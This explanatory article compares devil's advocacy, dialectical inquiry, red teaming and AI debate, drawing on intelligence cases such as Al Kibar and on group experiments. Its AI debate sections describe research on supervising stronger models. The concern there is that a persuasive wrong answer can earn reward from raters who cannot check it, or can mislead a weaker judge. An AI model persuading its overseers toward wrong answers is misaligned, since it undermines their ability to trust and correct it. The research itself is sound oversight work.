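# Assigned adversarial argument in intelligence analysis and AI debate

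## What assigned argument is and how to measure whether it helps

Assigned adversarial argument is the practice of telling someone to argue a particular side of a question, whatever that person believes, so that the decision-maker hears a case they might not otherwise hear. The best-known version is devil's advocacy. Marchio (2023) recounts in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* that Pope Sixtus V created the office of devil's advocate in the late sixteenth century to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood, and that American intelligence officials had tried out the role at a meeting of China analysts by January 1974. Researchers have tested related methods on groups in laboratories since the 1970s. Since 2018, others have worked on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human or AI judge, who decides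 which answer is right.

US intelligence chiefs used assigned argument in 2007 to test a finding about a building at Al Kibar, in the eastern Syrian desert. In April, Israeli officials had given their American counterparts photographs of the building, which they believed was a nuclear reactor, and a CIA-led task force had checked the evidence and agreed. But US intelligence had wrongly concluded five years earlier that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and officials wanted to avoid another such mistake. In *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, Zenko, who interviewed senior Bush administration officials, writes that the intelligence chiefs therefore took the data outside the task force. They told a private-sector analyst with a security clearance to argue that the building was a reactor, and he or she reported within days that it was. They told a team of senior CIA weapons analysts to argue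 that it was not. "Prove to me that it is something else," Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, said to the team. The team spent a week considering other explanations, including chemical weapons, missiles and a vanity project of the Syrian president, and the best it could offer was that the building was a fake reactor. Stephen Hadley, the president's national security adviser, then weighed the results with a handful of other senior officials.

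An assigned position is one that a person or AI system has instructions to argue, whatever it believes. An analyst on the second team might have felt sure within an hour that the Israelis were right, but would still have been under the same order. Sincere dissent is disagreement by someone who holds the dissenting view. Practitioners have long suspected that the difference matters. In 1974, some of the intelligence officials whose views Marchio describes objected that a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone in the room knows that the advocate is playing a role.

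### The forms and how they differ

Several procedures go by overlapping names. It helps to ask of each one who argues, whether someone else assigns the side, and who decides.

| Form | Who argues | Does someone assign the side? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One appointed critic | Yes, against the favoured answer | The group, or the official it advises |
| Dialectical inquiry | Two sides, for a plan and a counter-plan | Yes, both sides | The group that hears them |
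| Red team | A group from outside the team that produced the finding or plan | It has a target; only sometimes a required conclusion | The official or commander who asked for the challenge |
| Competitive analysis | Two teams that assess the same question separately | Sometimes | Officials or a panel who compare the results |
| Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) | Nobody | No | The analyst |
| AI debate | Two AI systems | Usually | A human or AI judge |

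A devil's advocate has to criticise the favoured answer but need not offer another. In dialectical inquiry, the second side must argue a complete counter-plan built on assumptions opposite to the first side's. The distinction is less clear in practice. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook* (2012), written for the US Army, tells a devil's advocate to take a stated belief and prove its opposite, which is close to what Hayden asked for. The handbook also uses the name "red team analysis" for an exercise in which analysts imitate an enemy leader's thinking. The purpose of that exercise is to predict an adversary, not to challenge a colleague's finding.

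In competitive analysis, the two teams may already hold different views, in which case nobody is arguing an assigned position. The Army handbook calls the method Team A/Team B and recommends it for offices that already contain rival camps. It adds that where positions have hardened, managers can assign analysts to the side they normally oppose, to make them more aware of their own assumptions. Each team presents its case and rebuts the other's before a "jury of peers", who question both teams and recommend further research. Al Kibar was a hybrid by these definitions, because two outside groups worked separately on the same question, but each was assigned its conclusion.

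In ACH, one analyst uses a table to rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Like the other methods, ACH aims to stop people from settling on one answer too early, but it has no opponent. That makes it a useful comparison, because if a table does as well as an adversary, the adversary may not be worth the effort.

AI debate normally assigns the sides, but it doesn't have to. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), the researchers asked each model which position it preferred to defend.

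### A judge who knows less than the debaters

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on problems that their supervisors cannot check. Developers train these systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the ratings are only as reliable as the raters' ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. When raters cannot check an answer, a persuasive wrong one can earn the same reward as a right one. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* (2024), the computer scientist Julian Michael asked, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" Geoffrey Irving and colleagues set out the hope in 2018 that two equally capable systems will expose each other's errors, leaving the judge with the easier job of deciding which argument survives. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. The size and kind of the judge's disadvantage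 vary considerably between experiments. In some, the judge has not read a document that the debaters can see, while in others the judge has all the material but is less skilled at reasoning about it. Irving told Quanta that researchers still need to ask in what way the debaters know more. Officials like Hadley face a mild version of the same difficulty when they rely on specialists to interpret a photograph.

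### What might improve

Hadley and others told Zenko that the exercise had given them more confidence, but confidence can rise without judgment improving. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, cites academic studies in which using a devil's advocate sometimes strengthened people's faith in the hypothesis they already preferred. So anyone testing whether a procedure works has to say what it is supposed to improve, and there are at least six possibilities.

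Accuracy is the share of judgments that prove right or, where people give probabilities, how close those probabilities come to the truth. Most people have this measure in mind, but it requires knowing the answer. Intelligence agencies often do not know the answer for years, if ever, and Artner and colleagues found that the agencies' routine reviews of finished reports do not assess accuracy.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove right. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, defines "likely" in its *Analytic Standards* (2015) as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95. An analyst who calls a hundred events likely is well calibrated if between 55 and 80 of them happen. Calibration alone is a weak test. Someone who says "fifty per cent" to every question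 in a set where half the answers are yes is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which answers are yes.

A person's probabilities are coherent if they fit together. If a building must be exactly one of a reactor, a power plant or a water treatment works, the three probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. An analyst who gives them 70, 30 and 20 has made a mistake, and anyone can see it without knowing what the building is. Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong, as they would be if the analyst gave 90 per cent to the power plant and 5 to each of the others and the building was a reactor.

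The remaining measures need no correct answer. Breadth is how much information people look for or how many alternatives they consider. Rated quality is the score that assessors give a decision or report, and it is often the best measure researchers have for a business problem. Satisfaction is how satisfied participants say they are with the process or its result.

A group can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on … group decision making*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better-rated recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or an unopposed expert. Groups that met by computer also considered more alternatives than groups that met in person. The computer groups liked the process more, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree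 and were no happier with the decision. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts trained in ACH with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group was better at assessing how useful each piece of information was, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

Suppose a group would get 80 of 100 questions right without an objector. An objector persuades the group to correct half of its 20 wrong answers, but also talks it out of one in eight of its 80 right ones. Each change affects ten answers, so accuracy stays at 80%, even though the group considered more alternatives on every question and assessors may well have rated its reasoning more highly.

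Official standards partly recognise the distinction. ODNI lists "analysis of alternatives" and "accurate judgments" as separate requirements. The hope is that analysing alternatives leads to accurate judgments, but Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identified this as an assumption. They ran two experiments on whether assessors could apply the standards consistently and whether high marks corresponded to good reasoning. They left the question of whether good reasoning leads to accurate judgment for a future study.

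### Better than what?

Even with the measure settled, "it helped" is an incomplete claim until one knows what the procedure beat.

The easiest comparison for assigned argument to beat is with people who get neither the procedure nor the information that comes with it. In a 2024 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, described in Quanta Magazine, AI debaters who could read a science fiction story argued about it before AI judges who had not read it. The judges picked the right answer 76 per cent of the time after hearing debaters trained to be persuasive, and 54 per cent of the time without a debate, barely better than a coin toss. Without a debate, the judges had almost no information about the story, so part of the gain may come simply from hearing what is in it.

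A second comparison is between debate and assigned consultancy, in which a single AI system argues to the judge for an answer it was given. That answer is usually set to be wrong half the time. If judges do better with debate, then hearing an opponent is better than hearing only one side without knowing whether it is honest. Assigned consultancy is not very hard to beat, because a persuasive consultant will mislead the judge in many of the cases where its answer is wrong. Open consultancy, where the system chooses which answer to argue for, is usually harder to beat, since a capable system will mostly choose correctly.

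The third comparison is with the judge alone, answering the same question from the same material without any arguments. It is the right comparison when the judge already has some competence, because arguments can then make the judge's answers worse. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer before and after a debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could plausibly be due to chance.

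Confusing these comparisons can make accounts of the same experiment seem to conflict. Quanta Magazine reported that debate raised accuracy on every task in a 2024 Google DeepMind study. Carro and colleagues write that, in the same study, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered directly when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge. Both statements can be true if Quanta was comparing debate with a single advocate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by comparing debate with both a single advocate and a judge who sees only the problem and the proposed answer.

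Showing that one procedure outperforms another requires a direct test of the difference between the changes they produce. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the headline tests instead compare each group with its own starting point, and the two groups started ten percentage points apart. People who heard a single advocate went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent correct, which is no improvement, but this does not establish that debate worked better than a single advocate.

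### Experiments and historical cases

The Al Kibar task force had reached the same conclusion as the two outside groups before either group began, so the case is not clear evidence that assigned argument helped, although Zenko calls it a classic example of red teaming. Artner and colleagues raise the same problem with judging techniques from individual reports, since analysts might have reached the same conclusions without the techniques. Hayden (2008), in *Director's Remarks at the Los Angeles World Affairs Council*, described how analysts had earlier listed the inconsistencies in each competing hypothesis, including a conventional power plant and a water treatment facility, and found the reactor hypothesis the hardest to refute. This procedure was essentially ACH, though not by name. Because several methods pointed to the same conclusion, nobody can tell which of them mattered, if any did.

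An experiment deals with this by having some people use the procedure and others work without it, on many questions whose answers the researchers already know. It can also show that an apparent gain is too small to rely on. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate on one subtopic improved judges' answers on a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers, but its own test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the data offer no evidence that the gain was more than chance. Experiments also need to be repeated. RAND's review cites a 2000 study of military analysts in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one controlled experiment and had little effect in another.

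Experiments are less realistic than historical cases. The people in Carro and colleagues' study were non-experts reading short arguments, and no career or war depended on the answer. Unlike such a study, a historical case can show whether an agency can find qualified outsiders while keeping a secret, and whether a president's advisers will listen to them. It can also show a procedure producing a result nobody had asked for. In the Al Kibar case, the outside groups found no plant for extracting bomb-grade plutonium and no sign of work on a weapon. Hayden therefore reported high confidence that the building was a reactor and low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, and President Bush told the Israeli prime minister that he could not justify an attack.

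## Appointing someone to object: what group experiments found

Most experiments on appointed objectors go back to a field study that the management researcher Richard Mason published in 1969. Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, describes how Mason found a company whose top executives had split into two camps with almost opposite views of how the business worked. They had to decide on a plan before anyone could test the assumptions behind either view. Mason presented both cases to the executives himself and showed that each of the company's ordinary operating figures, such as profit and return on investment, could support either plan. The executives had thought they were arguing about the figures, but they actually disagreed about what to assume. After hearing both cases, they drew up a new plan.

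Mason's executives already believed in their opposing plans. Later experimenters mostly had to create the opposition by giving people sides.

### The two procedures

In later group experiments on dialectical inquiry, half the group wrote a plan and listed its assumptions. The other half negated those assumptions and built a counter-plan on the negated versions. The two halves debated, and then the whole group worked out a final plan.

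Devil's advocacy is shorter than dialectical inquiry. *A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro, 1984) uses a version adapted from Mason, in which planners write a plan, present it at a briefing, hear a critique and write a final plan. Suppose a firm expects sales to grow and wants to build a factory. A devil's advocate can ask where the sales forecast came from and stop there, while the opposing side in dialectical inquiry has to assume that sales will shrink and say what the firm should do about it.

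Experimenters have compared these procedures with two main alternatives. In the "expert" condition, participants receive a recommended plan that nobody opposes. In the "consensus" condition, a group talks until it agrees.

Mason and his colleagues later used dialectical inquiry in other organisations and reported that it helped managers. But they had no comparison groups, and Chanin and colleagues point out that the evidence of success was the opinion of the participants or the researchers themselves.

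### Objections on paper

Richard Cosier, a management researcher who doubted these reports, tested greatly simplified versions of the procedures in the laboratory. In a 1978 experiment that Simko describes, 108 business undergraduates played the manager of a small shop selling two products. They made eight rounds of decisions on matters such as prices and advertising. After the second round, some students received an expert's plan, some the plan with a critique, and some the plan with a counter-plan. The rest received no advice. Students who received the critique made more profit than those who received the plan alone or with the counter-plan in all three simulated markets. They made more profit than students who received no advice in two of the three.

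Each student in this experiment read a document and made decisions without debating anyone, so "dialectical inquiry" here meant reading two plans instead of one.

Cosier and his colleague Charles Schwenk also used prediction tasks. In 1980 they asked 96 undergraduates to predict a company's price-earnings ratio from its liquidity, inventory turnover and debt. In such tasks, the experimenter decides beforehand how strongly each number is related to the answer and how much the answer varies by chance. Participants must work out the relationship from examples and advice. The experimenter knows the right answer, so nobody has to rate the quality of a prediction.

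Cosier and Schwenk thought that devil's advocacy had an advantage in such a task because a critique does not ask the reader to choose between two contradictory plans. If an expert gives debt too much weight, a critique can send the reader back to the data. A counter-plan offers another set of weights, which may be just as wrong, and the reader may just pick one of the two. A later experiment by Schwenk fits this explanation. Students who received a critique, either alone or with a counter-plan, did better than students who received only a counter-plan. Chanin and his colleague Harris Shapiro concluded instead that Cosier and Schwenk had weakened dialectical inquiry by leaving criticism out of it.

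The prediction experiments were also inconsistent. Cosier reported in 1980 that the two methods did not differ significantly overall, and that the order in which people worked through the decision contexts affected the results. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, also found signs that the order of presentation mattered, and argued that biases in the task had influenced earlier findings. In another experiment that Simko recounts, 84 MBA students rated conflicting predictions as more helpful than predictions that broadly agreed, but seeing conflicting predictions did not make their own more accurate.

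### Groups that argued

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan revived the argument in 1986 with an experiment in which groups of MBA students discussed a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Management experts scored each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Simko reports that the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups scored higher than the consensus groups on both measures. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at revealing assumptions.

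Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of the group's decision than members of the other groups. For a real organisation, this is a serious drawback of appointing someone to object, because the people who argue over a plan often have to carry it out.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Using managers matters because most of this research uses students. Here too, people re-examined their assumptions and recommendations more critically under the conflict procedures than under consensus, and accepted the result less readily.

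Conflict groups may produce better-rated plans because they use their members' abilities more fully. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with the work of its individual members. Groups using either conflict procedure produced recommendations and assumptions of higher quality than their average member did, but consensus groups did not. The consensus groups therefore seem to have wasted some of what their members could contribute. It is less clear whether the opposition itself prevented this waste, because both conflict procedures also make people go back to a plan after writing it. A group told to check its own plan a second time might get some of the same benefit.

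### What the judges were scoring

A business case has no known correct answer, so experimenters asked experts to grade the plans. Experts can judge whether a plan is well argued, but they cannot know whether it would have worked. Simko adds that a group can analyze a case fully in a few hours, and that nobody has to live with the consequences of the decision.

Cosier and Aplin (1980) gave the same case to 32 planners from the charity United Way of America, who worked alone and by post, and randomly assigned them to four conditions. Judges rated the dialectical inquiry reports as generally inferior and thought the devil's advocacy reports took a more appropriate degree of risk. According to Simko, the judges complained that the dialectical inquiry plans were too cautious. Because nobody put the plans into effect, the study shows that the judges had more appetite for risk than the planners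 who had read two conflicting plans, but not whether those planners were too cautious.

Scoring the assumptions is also a problem because groups using dialectical inquiry are told to write theirs down and argue about them. They will probably hand in better lists than other groups, whether or not their decisions are any better. Ratings of the recommendations are less affected, although a judge who has just read a careful list of assumptions may well think more highly of the recommendation that follows.

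### Scoring by profit

Chanin and his colleagues tried to avoid relying on judges by using a business simulation, in which a computer calculates each firm's performance. In their 1984 experiment, 94 final-year students formed 24 firms and ran them for three simulated years. Six firms used dialectical inquiry and six used devil's advocacy. Another six used the nominal group technique, in which members write down ideas separately, discuss them and vote. The last six used a simplified form of the Delphi method, in which members submit plans separately and receive a summary of everyone's views.

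| Method | Firms finishing in the top half of their industry, out of six | Average return on investment |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical inquiry | 6 | 16.1% |
| Devil's advocacy | 3 | 13.8% |
| Nominal group technique | 2 | 13.6% |
| Simplified Delphi | 1 | 9.4% |

This is the reverse of Cosier's result. Devil's advocacy also did not do significantly better than the nominal group technique, which is designed to limit conflict. But the numbers are small, and the firms competed with one another, so a good year for one could mean a bad year for its rivals. No firms simply talked things over, so the experiment cannot show how much any of the methods improved on ordinary discussion.

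Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, tested Schweiger's three procedures in the same game and added groups that had no set procedure. There were 16 groups of students and eight groups of managers, all with four members. The dialectical inquiry groups spent more on factories and on research than any of the others. Chanin and Simko took this as evidence of better long-term planning, but a firm can also spend too much on factories. Members of both kinds of conflict group were more satisfied with the planning approach than members of consensus groups, the opposite of what Schweiger's team had found with a case study. The managers' part of the experiment had only two groups for each procedure, which is too few to conclude that people enjoy arguing, but the result does suggest that whether conflict leaves members dissatisfied depends on the task.

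Simko's own experiments tested a way to reduce the friction, called "dialectical exchange", in which two subgroups each write a plan and then argue for the other's. Simko ran the game with undergraduates, MBA students and managers. Exchange groups performed about as well as groups using ordinary dialectical inquiry, and both outperformed consensus groups, but the exchange groups reported significantly less conflict. Anyone who expects a debate to become personal could easily try this.

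### Which procedure is better?

By the late 1980s, supporters of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had been arguing in the management journals for a decade. Cosier's experiments mostly favoured devil's advocacy, while Chanin's favoured a version of dialectical inquiry that Chanin had helped to develop. In *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, Schwenk (1989) tried to settle the dispute by statistically combining the results of earlier studies, and reached different conclusions from a previous review of the same studies. In Simko's summary of the result, neither method was superior to the other as a way of introducing conflict.

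Both methods may work even if neither outperforms the other. Valacich and Schwenk, whose own experiment favoured devil's advocacy, summarised two decades of research as showing that both techniques improve group performance over an expert's unopposed plan. This is a fairly weak test, because a group that beats such a plan may do no better than a group of sensible people discussing the problem freely.

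In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counted 52 studies in the fifty years after Mason's. The case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favour devil's advocacy. Fjermestad also found that results depend on whether participants take an active or a passive part, which helps to explain the long disagreement. A group that has to write a counter-plan learns what the original plan took for granted and can ask the people who wrote it to defend it, whereas someone who reads a counter-plan alone has two finished proposals and nobody to question. Chanin and colleagues questioned whether the two situations should be compared at all, since one involves conflict between people and the other a conflict in one person's head.

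The kind of problem also differs. A prediction task has a fixed relationship to discover, and a second theory about it may only hinder the search. Mason's executives did not agree on what their problem was, and a complete alternative is most useful in that situation. The evidence gives little reason to prepare a full counter-plan when the question is well defined and a critic can find the mistakes without one.

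### Language models as the objector

A committee can use a language model as its devil's advocate instead of appointing one of its members. Chiang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with groups making predictions about risk. According to Han and Martelaro's summary in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), it improved decisions under the right conditions.

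The most informative recent experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), used a task with a correct answer. Groups of three strangers met in a text chat to choose one of three candidates for a university post. Everyone knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but nobody could see all ten ratings for each candidate. For each candidate, each person saw four ratings that the whole group could see and two that nobody else could. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, and B and C had three each, but A led on only one member's sheet, while B led on another and C on the third. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Groups often fail at such tasks because they spend their time on facts that everybody already has.

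A third of the groups had no AI facilitator. In another third, the facilitator messaged each member privately, and in the rest it messaged the whole group. Whenever someone posted a message, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. If the highest rating was above 70, it wrote that kind of message. Quick agreement without objections raised the rating for devil's advocacy. To play devil's advocate, the model named the group's favourite candidate and picked a rival, without knowing which candidate was best. It then argued for the rival in under 75 words, although a devil's advocate strictly only has to argue against the favourite.

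The number of groups that chose correctly rose from 15 of 46 (33 per cent) without the facilitator to 26 of 46 (57 per cent) with it, and was the same whether the messages were private or public. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large.

Some of the effect may have come from the facilitator's summaries rather than the objections. Almost everyone in the facilitated groups received a summary, while the devil's advocate messages reached 56 per cent of participants in the private version and 76 per cent in the public one. A good summary could help a great deal by itself in a task where people lose track of thirty ratings. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need groups whose facilitator summarised and prompted but never objected. Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a language model got groups to share more information without reliably improving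 their decisions, so facilitation alone does not guarantee better decisions.

The scoring also complicates the result, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A. The facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously for someone, with odds more than four times as high as those of the unaided groups. They also sent nearly 60 per cent more messages agreeing with a choice. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already favoured A. That would be surprising, since the system included a devil's advocate, whose job is to stop people from agreeing too soon. Members may have agreed more easily once somebody had raised the objections and the group had answered them, but the experiment did not test that.

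Groups with the public facilitator shared an average of 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only one member had known, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. Groups with private messages averaged 1.9, which is not a clear improvement. But they chose correctly as often as the groups with the public facilitator, so sharing more facts can't fully explain the correct choices.

In a recent experiment, Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students, working alone, to improve a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. Some faced objections from an AI agent speaking for residents and city staff, some read written steps for thinking up such objections, and some only reflected on their work. Both the agent and the written steps led students to report more reconsideration and make more improvements than reflection did. Students with the agent produced and discarded more ideas than those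 with the written steps. Since the written steps also helped, a team without a suitable AI system could start with a checklist of such steps.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied the social penalty for objecting. They formed 24 groups of four, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one condition, a language model challenged the majority every eight turns, usually with a question. These challenges made the atmosphere more flexible and increased satisfaction, whereas Schweiger's MBA students had been less satisfied after arguing among themselves. One possible reason is that nobody had to take the blame for a machine's objection. In another condition, the junior could also send an objection privately to the model, which reworded it and posted it as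 its own. Juniors participated more in this condition but felt less safe and less satisfied, even though the system hid who had objected.

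## Whether the objector needs to believe the objection

Intelligence officials complained in 1974 that everyone knows a devil's advocate is playing a role. Psychologists have since tested whether that matters. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist who had doubted the technique for years, began the work in 1998 with three graduate students at Berkeley.

### The same words under two labels

Nemeth describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Everyone started below $150,000, as Nemeth had expected from earlier tests. The messages each person received came from a script. Two of the others always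 agreed with the participant. In some groups the third, "person B", agreed too. In other groups B argued for high compensation, either as B's own opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted them, separated people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read, and noted whether the thoughts favoured the participant's position or considered both sides. People who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most ideas of their own and gave both sides balanced attention. People who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position than the first group did.

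Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate does the opposite of what its supporters want, because people convince themselves that they were right all along. The comparison with sincere dissent does not establish that. To show that a devil's advocate makes people more one-sided, a study would have to compare people who heard one with people who heard no objection.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether knowing the advocate's real view helps the group. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every group. In some groups the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the others she was a devil's advocate, and the group either did not know her real view, knew that she agreed with the majority, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. Participants then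 proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the three devil's advocates. What the group knew about the advocate's real view made no difference.

This result is strange because the advocate who believed her case held the same opinion as the sincere dissenter and expressed it in the same words, and everyone knew it. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked her to object. The conclusion that the three kinds of advocate are equally ineffective would be safer if the experiment was large, since a small one can easily miss a modest difference, but Nemeth's article in Spirituality & Health does not give the number of participants.

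Both experiments measured thinking rather than accuracy. There is no correct amount of compensation for pain and suffering, and someone who has considered both sides carefully can still settle on a worse figure.

### Looking for evidence and abandoning a losing course

Groups that have reached a provisional decision tend to look for information that supports it. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied this with 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement prevented a one-sided search more effectively than devil's advocacy did. The researchers identified confidence as an important part of the explanation, presumably because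 people who are less sure of a choice are more willing to read the case against it.

*Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making* (Frey and Schulz-Hardt, 2001) reports that devil's advocacy reduced confirmation bias, but by less than real disagreement did. When all the members of a group agree, that smaller reduction may be the best available. The paper also reports that the bias was stronger in groups with a directive leader.

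Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied people's tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Participants first said how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, the tendency to persist fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. So an appointed objector may be useful even when a sincere dissenter is present, perhaps because the procedure makes the group spend time on a disagreement it would rather settle quickly. But less persistence is not always better, since sticking with an investment after a bad year is sometimes right, and the paper discusses how rational the groups' behaviour was.

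### Right and wrong answers

Researchers have tested whether disagreement makes groups more accurate by using hidden profiles, tasks in which members have to pool their facts. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student saw only three of the best candidate's strengths and all three weaknesses, and saw four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others. Most students therefore began by preferring the wrong person. The researchers used these initial preferences to form the groups.

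| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one favoured the right candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had seen all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 54. One unanimous group picked its pilot without mentioning any facts about the candidates. But choosing at random among the four candidates would be right 25 per cent of the time, so disagreement between mistaken people did little more than offset the misleading facts. The larger gain came from having a member who already favoured the right candidate,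 which nobody can arrange without knowing the answer.

Several of the same researchers tried assigned positions on a similar task in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006). Twenty-eight groups of three chose between three options, such as flats to rent or job applicants. Half the groups talked freely. In the other half, each member argued for one option for three minutes, then another, then the last, regardless of which they preferred. Members switched because someone who defends one option throughout will never mention its faults.

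The groups with assigned positions mentioned 44 per cent of the facts that only one member held, compared with 38 per cent in free discussion, but they did not make significantly better decisions. In the three cases where the members' own facts were misleading, the groups chose correctly only 7 per cent of the time. When most or all members started with the same favourite, the group chose it 91 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that people heard the new facts but gave them less weight because those facts conflicted with a view they had already formed. The experiment was small and had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement.

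In another case, the members' own facts pointed to the right option from the start. The researchers included it to check whether arguing assigned sides would lead people to abandon a correct answer. Across the two kinds of group, 89 per cent chose correctly, and the procedure had no significant effect.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, had more success with a devil's advocate. Roberto (2012) explains in *Devil's Advocates* that the groups had to solve a murder mystery by combining clues held by different members. In some groups, the researchers told one member to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently. These groups made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The researchers did not observe the advocates at work, so it is hard to say what made the difference.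 Waddell and colleagues expect a devil's advocate to help less when each member's own clues are more misleading, which may be why assigned positions did not improve decisions in the experiment with flats and job applicants.

None of these hidden-profile experiments compared an appointed objector with a sincere one, and Schwenk's meta-analysis compared the assigned procedures with each other. So the evidence that sincere dissent is better concerns how people think and what they look for. It is still unknown how much accuracy a group loses by using an appointed objector instead.

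### Why belief might matter

Nemeth's explanation is that listeners treat a role-player differently from a sincere dissenter. They see little point in engaging with a role-player, who cannot be persuaded to change sides. A sincere dissenter also shows courage and keeps objecting, which makes the others wonder whether they are wrong. Others have pointed to the quality of the arguments. Han and Martelaro cite research in which appointed devil's advocates struggled to argue points they did not believe and produced superficial or unpersuasive objections.

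In Nemeth's experiments, the advocate and the sincere dissenter followed scripts with the same words and objected for equally long, so neither weaker arguments nor a lack of persistence can explain the difference in their effects. In an ordinary meeting, where nobody scripts the advocate's lines, both problems could make the advocate less effective.

The explanation that people discount insincere objections fits the compensation experiment much better than the management experiment, where the group knew that one of the advocates meant what she said. The important factor there seems to have been that somebody had asked her to say it. Because the experimenter had arranged the objection, participants may have treated it as part of the exercise.

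Real dissenters may also know something that the others do not. An analyst who doubts what a satellite photograph shows may have seen an earlier photograph of the same site. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the dissenting member had received all the facts and the majority only some, so the effect of dissent could not be separated from the effect of extra information. In their own experiment, disagreement helped even though the dissenters had no more information than anyone else, so superior knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Someone choosing a devil's advocate would still do well to pick a person who has seen different evidence.

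### What an objection tells the listener

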